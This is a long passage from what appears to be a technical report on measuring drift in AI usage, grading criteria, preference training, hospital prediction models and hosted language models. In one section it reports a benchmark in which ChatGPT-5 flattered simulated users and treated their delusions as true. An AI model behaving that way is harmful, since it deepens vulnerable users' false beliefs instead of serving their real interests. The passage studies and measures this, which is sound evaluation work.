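Anthropic's weekly samples can't settle the question either. Anthropic (2026) took the November sample just before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, and the February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. A major release, a winter holiday and a wave of new sign-ups all fell within the period compared, and the samples can't be used to separate their effects.

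A provider could measure a new feature's effect on requests much better with a staged rollout. If it gave the feature to a random tenth of its users two weeks early, it could compare the change in their requests with the change in everyone else's over those two weeks. Holidays and news would affect both groups about equally, so the remaining difference would be the effect of the feature.

### From conversation to delegation

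A user can also keep asking for the same thing but expect the model to do more of the work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use of Claude had been conversational a year earlier, but that a growing share now consisted of long tasks in Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, a related product. Claude can work with tools for hours in both.

Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 types of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from differences in the kinds of output. Claude Code users choose the strongest models far more often, but this explains only part of the gap, since 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet, the mid-range model.

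Requests for blog posts were similar in chat, Cowork and Claude Code, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A classifier would label both "blog post" and record no change, even though what counts as acceptable has probably changed a great deal. A first draft with the wrong tone is fine if the user is going to make twelve more suggestions, but not if the user sends one instruction and comes back for a finished article. Requirements that users once supplied along the way now have to be in the prompt, or the model has to guess them.

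The trend is not uniform. Between November and February, collaborative use rose slightly on Claude.ai, and fully delegated use fell sharply in the API sample. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a faster move inside Anthropic, where setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of employees' interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An AI developer's staff are not typical users, but requests of this kind barely existed when many current test sets were written.

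Delegation also moves requests from one product's log to another's. After August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, largely because programmers moved to Claude Code. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that a similar move explains the decline of technical help in ChatGPT. A decline in chat logs alone therefore doesn't show that programmers are using AI less. OpenAI has continued its series to September 2026 in *Signals individual data* (2026), but the data exclude business accounts and its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

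A change in the unit of counting can look like a shift in demand. Claude Code, for example, splits a programming job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call as a separate task. A team that tracks "the share of requests" should decide beforehand whether a request is a message, a session or a finished job.

### Criteria that change during grading

Requirements are harder to track because people often don't know them in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents EvalGen, an interface that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, turns them into code or into prompts for a grading model, and uses people's judgments to test whether the checks match what those people want.

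Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading outputs also helps them define their criteria. They called this *criteria drift*. Some criteria even appeared to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand. Something similar happened to the Brazilian team that Ferreira and colleagues followed, which came to judge its topics by the government's taxonomy when it compared the two.

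Criteria drift can make two equally good models receive different scores. In the assistant example, 95% of the short answers are acceptable under the original rule and 70% once users require sources. Suppose a manager grades 100 short answers from the old model, then notices an invented fact and starts requiring sources. She then grades 100 answers from the new model, which is exactly as good. The old model scores 95% and the new one 70%, so the team cancels a harmless release. If she had graded all 200 answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, both models would have scored about 82.5%. That is not the correct score under either rule, but the comparison between the models would have been fair.

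The team can check for criteria drift by mixing some earlier outputs in with the new ones to be graded again. If the grader is just inconsistent, about as many verdicts should change from acceptable to unacceptable as the other way round. If 15 of 100 repeated verdicts change and 12 of those become stricter, the standard has probably risen, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The grader should then regrade the earlier outputs by the final standard.

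Because of criteria drift, a release gate's rubric can be out of date from the start if the team writes it before anyone has looked at many outputs. If the team continually revises the rubric, scores from different months are not directly comparable. If the team saves the graded outputs as well as the scores, it can rescore the old outputs under the revised rubric.

Users' expectations may also rise as they learn what AI can do. In a survey linked to usage data, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do on its own now and in a year. Close to six in ten chose a higher range for the following year. The question was about AI's capability, not users' standards, and about half of the respondents were programmers or managers. Even so, users who expect AI to complete a task next year may be less willing to accept an outline by then.

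### Training on old preferences

Developers build users' requirements into a language model partly through preference training. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. The usual theory assumes that a hidden reward r determines the choice:

P(y is preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

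In this model, people choose each answer half the time if the two rewards are equal. The reward r has no subscript t, so the model treats a comparison from two years ago and one from this morning as equally good evidence of what people want now.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, uses the comparisons without first estimating r. For comparison i, with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

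ℓ_i = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly the method holds π close to π_ref. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Ordinary DPO averages ℓ_i over all comparisons with equal weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) presents a non-stationary version, NS-DPO, which gives older comparisons less weight:

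L = (1/N) · Σ_i γ^(T − t_i) · ℓ_i

Here T is the present, t_i is the time of comparison i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose a team collects the same number of comparisons each month for a year, between a short answer and the same answer with sources. In the first nine months, 30% of people prefer the answer with sources, and in the last three, 90% do. With equal weights, the answer with sources wins only 45% of comparisons, so training favours the short answer, which most users no longer prefer. If each month counts for 0.7 times as much as the month after it, the weighted share rises to 70%, and training favours the answer with sources.

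The weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the effective-sample-size formula, the twelve months of data are now equivalent to only about five and a half. If people's wishes hadn't changed, the team would have lost more than half of its evidence with no benefit. Choosing γ therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a window. If the team knew the date of the change, it could use the last three months alone and get the correct 90%.

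*Right Now, Wrong Then* tests NS-DPO in an artificial environment with known features, where it did better than ordinary DPO after preferences changed. The paper also compares NS-DPO with SW-DPO, which uses a sliding window and so ignores old comparisons entirely. Other experiments use the language model Llama 2, with several types and strengths of preference change. The researchers simulated every change in preferences, so the experiments test whether discounting works. Like the simulated borrowers in the credit-scoring test, they provide no evidence of how fast real people's preferences change, which a team would need to know to choose γ.

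Discounting also doesn't show whether any rater changed their mind. If a company replaces its raters with a stricter group in October, the comparisons change that month even though no individual rater's taste has changed.

### New users, new tasks and stricter standards

The same ambiguity affects usage logs. In the assistant example, multi-step tasks grew from 20% of requests to 50%. Everyone could have begun to send more of them, or the original users could have stayed at 20% while a new group, whose requests are 80% multi-step tasks, grew to half of the traffic. The totals are the same in both cases, but the company might build a better model for everyone if habits changed and a separate product if a new group arrived.

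Separating these two cases requires each user's sign-up date. Chatterji and colleagues had these dates and found that ChatGPT's move away from work came mainly from existing users changing their habits. The non-work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 rose at almost exactly the same rate as the share among all users. People who joined later used ChatGPT less for work, but this accounted for only a small part of the trend. Messages per user also grew within every sign-up cohort, which the researchers attribute partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities. The effect of better models on usage is the kind of feedback from model to data that the theory of performative prediction describes.

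Comparing newer and more experienced users at a single moment can suggest that people turn to work as they gain experience, even when every group is moving towards personal use. On Claude.ai in February 2026, people who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. ChatGPT's earlier users also used it more for work than later users did at any given time, though all of them moved towards personal use. Anthropic acknowledges that its early users may always have been different, and that the comparison leaves out people who gave up on Claude.

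Following the same people avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task that OpenAI distinguishes. The count of tasks tried is cumulative, so someone who made one picture in January and never made another still counts as having tried images. This makes it good evidence that people try new kinds of task, but weaker evidence of a lasting change in their requests.

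Experience may also improve how people write requests. Among people who had used Claude for at least six months, the conversation success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than among newer users, and about 3 points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. Claude itself judged success. If the difference is at least partly due to learning, and not just to dissatisfied users leaving, the share of acceptable responses can rise while the model and the list of tasks stay the same, because people make better requests within each task.

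A stricter standard is the hardest of the three causes to identify in a log. Users who start to want sources may complain more, send more follow-up messages or leave, but they would do the same if the model got worse. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Satisfaction was about three times as common as dissatisfaction in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

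The changing mix of topics can explain little of that rise. Self-expression had the best ratio, at more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia. If each topic's ratio was constant and users reacted equally often in every topic, the changes in the table above would add no more than about two points, even with the most favourable possible ratios for the other topics. Better models probably contributed to the rest, and better-worded requests or more lenient users may have too. Users' standards could even have risen throughout, if the answers improved faster.

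To isolate changes in the standard, a team can re-mark stored answers, as suggested for the controlled experiments, but with current users as the graders. The team mixes 100 answers from the time of release with current ones, and the users grade them all without knowing which are old. If the old answers passed 95% of the time at release and pass 70% of the time now, neither the model nor the requests can have caused the drop. The graders should come from the same group of users as before, because a change in users could again be mistaken for a stricter standard. The team should also leave out questions whose correct answers have changed since release, such as those about the earnings limit for a benefit.

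## Prediction models followed in hospitals

If a model gives a hospital patient a 20% risk of kidney injury, the patient's record will later show whether the injury occurred, so the hospital does not need a panel of graders to judge the forecast. Researchers can therefore measure a fixed model's errors year after year, which is seldom possible for a chatbot. Some researchers follow models in live use, but most replay stored records in date order, as if the model had been running at the time.

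### Discrimination and calibration

Medical studies usually report two kinds of accuracy. The first, *discrimination*, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Studies usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

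Calibration is how well predicted risks match what happens. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about a fifth should have the event. *Perioperative risk scores* describes two common checks. One compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The other, the calibration slope, falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, such as close to 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%.

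A model's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays the same. If an error doubled every predicted risk, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would not change, but a hospital that closely monitors everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would start monitoring patients whose real risk is just over 5%.

### Nine years of kidney-injury forecasts

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on the following nine years. All seven kept their discrimination, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

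Label shift would produce this combination. When injuries become rarer, the ranking is as good as ever, but every predicted risk is too high. The correction multiplies each patient's odds by

[0.062 / (1 − 0.062)] / [0.077 / (1 − 0.077)] = 0.79

A predicted risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, becomes about 16.5%. The real change was more complicated. Davis, Lasko and colleagues linked the growing overestimation strongly to the falling injury rate, but they also found that the relationships between patients' characteristics and injury had changed. Those changes coincided with differences between the models.

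Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks drifted least. Their overestimation stayed small and stable, while that of the regression models grew. However, in Davis (2017), *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a simpler model, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, drifted about as little as a random forest in predicting death within 30 days.

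A more extreme case is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8%, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. If a hospital had then used the score to judge its surgeons, a surgeon with average results would have appeared to have 63% fewer deaths than expected.

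A model's ability to rank patients by risk can last for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model. The best model, at 0.881, used data from 2013, so newer data did not always help.

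### A new record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. The old system filed heart rate under the code 211 and the new one under 220045. A model that looked for code 211 would find no heart rates in the new system's records, although nurses were still measuring every patient's heart rate.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how much a change in record format harmed predictions, using 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. For each year, they retrained four types of model on all earlier records and tested them on that year's patients. With the raw codes, a random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. Retraining was slow to help because the first records in the new format were a small part of the accumulated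 data. Only one of the four models, a neural network designed to handle missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

To fix this, clinical experts grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 categories, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. This reduced the random forest's largest drop in performance from 0.29 to 0.06. Grouping the codes automatically by their written descriptions helped only some models. Experts would have to repeat the manual grouping for another hospital's database, but for an announced software change, manual grouping is probably better than waiting for new training data.

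An ordinary shuffled test would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together, the random forest using raw codes averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 on future years. With the grouped measurements, the averages were 0.86 and 0.85.

A sudden change in a laboratory can also affect a model's inputs gradually. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to choose chronic patients for follow-up by nurses. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in mid-2023. Clalit traced the shift to a new test kit that its laboratories had adopted in March. The model uses each patient's most recent result, so presumably results from the old kit remained in the data until patients took the test again. Although the drift appeared gradual, the repair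 would be the same as for an abrupt shift, converting results from one kit to the other.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

The first wave of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

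Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were absent. If the hospitals had lost only patients who would not have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the model would still have issued 953 alerts a day, for 14% of the remaining patients. It issued 410 more a day than that, so the hospitals also had more patients whom the model scored as high-risk.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been right that these patients were very ill. They note that accurate alerts can still overload a hospital, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19 patients. If so, the requirement had changed too, because patients with the same warning now needed a different response. The rise from 9% to 21% took only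 three weeks, so a monthly review could have missed it until it was nearly over.

### Splitting a loss between time and infrastructure

Hospitals often test a model on one copy of their data and run it on another. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much this affects a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The model is a logistic regression trained on 175,934 stays at University of Michigan Health between 2013 and 2017, and it calculates every patient's risk once a day.

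The researchers trained and tested the model on data from a research database that receives hospital records after a delay of a day to a week. By then, staff have filled in missing entries and corrected others. Live predictions require data sooner, so the team built a second pipeline that delivered current data within eight hours. They ran the model on this data from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing the scores to the staff treating the patients.

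The live results and the previous year's test differed in both year and pipeline, so comparing them could not separate the two effects. The researchers later went back to the research database, extracted the same patients' records from the live year, and ran the same model on those as well.

| Patients from | Data pipeline | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
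| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two only in infrastructure. The total loss in AUROC is therefore

(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

On this measure of ranking, the whole loss came from the live pipeline and none from the passage of time. However, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened by 0.023 with time and by only 0.003 with the change of pipeline. The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure, but that is true only of the ranking.

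The evidence is weak even for the ranking. Only 188 patients in the live year became infected, and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss is −0.033 to 0.056. Two earlier years from the research database, 2018–19 and 2019–20, also differed by 0.016. The Brier scores are more precise but hard to interpret. When about 0.6% of patients become infected, predicting 0.6% for everyone gives a Brier score of about 0.006, far better than 0.163. The researchers used each patient's highest score from the model. Those scores were useful for ranking patients, but the poor Brier score means they were far too high as probabilities from the start.

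The split also assumes an order, as in the assistant example. Ötles and colleagues changed the year first, then the pipeline. The reverse order would require data from the live pipeline for 2019–20, when it was not yet running.

Their search for causes is more convincing than the exact split. They compared the two versions of each patient's data and found that 20% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed in more than 1% of cases. In data from the first half of the live year, replacing the live record of past medications with the research version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. A data-feed fault also stopped the model on 10 days, and most of the patients whose two scores differed greatly were in hospital on those days.

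Some of these differences are easy to fix, such as two programs that process the same location codes differently. Others arise because doctors revise the record. They often cancel or change medication orders, so the team switched to recording the drugs that patients actually received. The pipeline is part of the served system π in the earlier formula because a different pipeline can change a patient's score even when the weights stay the same. A team can find such differences before release by running the model silently on live data for a few weeks.

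*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUROC when a model that predicts death after surgery went live. The model's developers had trained it on both inpatients and outpatients but used it only on inpatients. Outpatients rarely die, which probably makes them easy to rank as low-risk, so part of the fall could come from leaving them out.

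### Detecting shifts and choosing when to retrain

Outcomes may arrive too late to be useful for monitoring. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for shifts without using outcomes. The study simulated deployment of a model that predicted death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The detector compared the model's outputs for earlier patients with those for patients in a moving 14-day window.

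The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also found none over the pandemic as a whole, although the moving window picked up a shift in April 2020. It did detect a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Subasri and colleagues report that retraining after an alarm significantly improved performance during the pandemic.

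*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares ten retraining schedules for a model that predicts which children in the emergency department at Perth Children's Hospital will be admitted. The outcome of each prediction is known almost immediately. The researchers replayed 409,307 visits from 2018 to 2024, using the first year for the initial training. They added up the children's predicted probabilities to forecast the beds needed each day, then compared the forecasts with actual admissions, about 38 a day.

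| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining weekly but more than twice the bed error. Without retraining, the bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. Most of the drift came after the start of 2022, when Western Australia had its largest COVID-19 outbreak. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining with a quarter of the computation.

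The bed errors look too small to be averages of single-day errors. The weekly model's Brier score was 0.113, so even with perfect calibration, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about √(187 × 0.113) = 4.6 beds on a day with the average 187 visits, or an average absolute error of about 3.7 beds. Overestimates and underestimates may have partly cancelled out before averaging. The table is therefore more useful for choosing a schedule than for estimating how far off a given day's forecast will be.

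In another simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had a higher AUROC over the next six years (0.875) than in training (0.860), but its average bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did not raise it further (0.892).

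These results support frequent retraining where it is quick, as in Perth, where one round would take about five minutes. Davis, Lasko and colleagues recommend that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift as well as updating models every year or two. Scheduled retraining would have worked well for the Perth hospital, but it would not have helped much with the sepsis alerts, which needed a decision within weeks.

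### Approval for future updates

Retraining the model in a commercial medical device can create a legal problem, because a regulator approved the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan contains the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact (Akin Gump, *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still require a new application.

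For example, the maker of a kidney-injury model could plan to recalibrate it every year on recent admissions and release each new version only if it meets preset limits for calibration and missed cases. The plan would not cover turning the model into a sepsis detector.

The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019 and issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Such guidance is not legally binding. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA's priorities for 2026 include finalising guidance on these plans for medical devices generally. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and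 found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use the plans.

The plans make it easier to respond to expected drift, but they rely on their own stationarity assumption. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance tests in advance, so an update in 2028 may have to meet a standard written in 2025. The manufacturer also can't learn from a plan that a hospital has changed its test kit or record system, so someone at the hospital has to notice and report the change.

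### When treatment changes the outcome

Recorded outcomes are less reliable as labels once doctors act on a model's forecasts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of deterioration without treatment, and the hospital treats everyone above 25%. If treatment prevents a third of the cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. The model appears to overestimate the risk by 10 percentage points, although its forecasts were right for untreated patients and helped to prevent 10 cases. If the team retrains on these outcomes, the new model will give similar patients a risk of 20%, so the hospital will stop treating them and 30 in every 100 will deteriorate.

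The theory of performative prediction describes this feedback, which can also affect other models in the same hospital. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, showing that models in use can impair their own later performance and that of other models. Ötles and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. A hospital already using a model could hide the scores for a random group of patients, but that would be hard to justify if the model seems to save lives.

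Published studies probably also give an incomplete picture of how often models fail. Ötles and colleagues note that few researchers report how models perform in live use. A hospital that switches off a disappointing model has little reason to write a paper about it. The pause in Michigan became known because researchers there investigated it. Tests that replay stored records avoid some of this selection, since nobody has to keep a bad model running to test it, but they leave out delayed data, broken feeds and doctors' reactions.

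The tasks are also much narrower than those of a general assistant. A hospital model predicts one outcome for each patient, and the definition of death does not change when users raise their expectations. The Perth hospital gets about 5,600 labels a month at no extra cost because it already records who is admitted. A team that grades 20 of an assistant's answers a day gets about 600 a month, and must revise its grading criteria whenever users change their minds about what makes a good answer.

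## Repeated tests of hosted language models

A team that uses a hosted language model can't inspect its weights and, unlike the Perth hospital, doesn't get thousands of free labels a month. But it can check whether the model has changed by sending the same prompts to the same model name on two dates and comparing the answers. The prompts and the marking rule stay the same, so a real difference must come from the served model π.

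The meaning of a difference between test results depends on whether the model name is an alias or a snapshot. An alias, such as a name ending in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so its behaviour will change occasionally. A snapshot, which usually has a date in its name, should stay the same until the provider withdraws it.

Answers also vary by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites work by Atıl and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the random choice of words. A comparison of answers from two dates therefore needs a baseline for chance variation, such as Kaplan's null test.

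### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known test of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The test is now mostly of historical interest, but the dispute about it still matters. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

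| Model | Prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved because in June it reasoned before answering. In March it had tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to a different conclusion.

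The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability, and that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can distinguish primes from composites.

The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The June version of GPT-4 got 499 of the composites right but only 12 of the primes. It therefore scored 51.1% on the balanced set, about the same as random guessing, but would have scored 2.4% on the primes alone.

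The balanced test answers the second objection, because a model that always gives the same answer can't score 84% on it. The March version could therefore tell many primes from composites. The first objection largely stands. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 32.9 points with the step-by-step instruction and by 8.6 points without it, so most of the fall came from its failure to write out the steps. These answers don't show whether a different prompt would have made the June version reason correctly, but a company that kept using its old prompt would have lost the correct answers either way.

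A second task, counting the "happy" numbers in an interval, gave a similar result. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%. GPT-4 did improve on questions that require combining several facts.

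*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites another of the 2023 results, a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly. Chen and colleagues also found more formatting mistakes in the June code. A program that runs the raw output will fail on such mistakes, as Tursio's parser did, even if the code itself is correct.

Both versions were available by date through OpenAI's API, so the comparison was between two snapshots. It shows how much responses could change for someone who asked only for "GPT-4" and didn't know which version they were using, but it doesn't show that either snapshot changed.

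### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a trusting user who gets drawn into delusions or conspiracy theories. It held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, starting from 14 opening messages. Graders looked for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

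In early October 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 and GPT-4o through the API. They compared the results with mid-August results for the same two model names from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar ratio.

A language model graded both sets of conversations for this comparison. Human graders also scored the October conversations, and in their scores helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only about 2.6 to one. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a difference in the testing procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal.

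This test used the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI describes as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT, so a change in the model is no surprise. The change was an improvement, but anyone reading the August results in October would have had a badly outdated picture of the model. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such changes make benchmarking for safety "practically for naught". This goes too far, since their own GPT-4o results still held after the same two months.

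In their comparison of interfaces, GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API but 7.4 in the ChatGPT app, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. An app can add its own instructions, filters and routing, so repeated API tests can miss changes that affect the app's users, or detect changes that don't affect them.

### Changes behind a fixed name

The preprint *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) names two kinds of change that a provider can make behind a model name. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. Both change π, and an outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which one occurred.

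Providers have documented both version drift and product drift. In a case of version drift, Anthropic returned its model Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In a case of product drift, Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) contains a probable example of version drift. The study asks models about moral dilemmas using opposite wordings, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A model with a yes-no bias too often gives the same answer to both. The supplement reports that one model's behaviour changed between June and August 2026, although its identifier stayed the same. One component of its bias halved, and the share of repetitions in which it reasoned before answering rose from 59% to 100%.

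More frequent reasoning might be enough to explain the change. Suppose the bias is b_on when the model reasons and b_off when it doesn't. The average was then 0.59·b_on + 0.41·b_off in June and b_on in August. For the average to halve, b_off must be about 3.4 times b_on. That ratio is large but plausible, because reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall yes-no bias from 0.91 to roughly 0.2 in the main experiment. Kaplan's experiments also showed how differently the same weights can behave with reasoning on and off. A team that records only the model's name would miss this cause, but logging the amount of reasoning as well would help identify it.

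### A bias audit repeated after a year

Facchini's own experiment lasted 13 months and used 248,400 API calls. Each call asked a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini ran every combination 25 times, making 5,400 calls for each pairing of model and pitch.

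The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Exactly a year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. Facchini therefore tested GPT-4.1 again along with the successors of all four models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A third round followed five weeks later, in October 2026.

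GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities in 2026, but less than in 2025. On average, it offered them €12,966 more than other founders, down from €16,950. Facchini's main measure of this premium, Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts), fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

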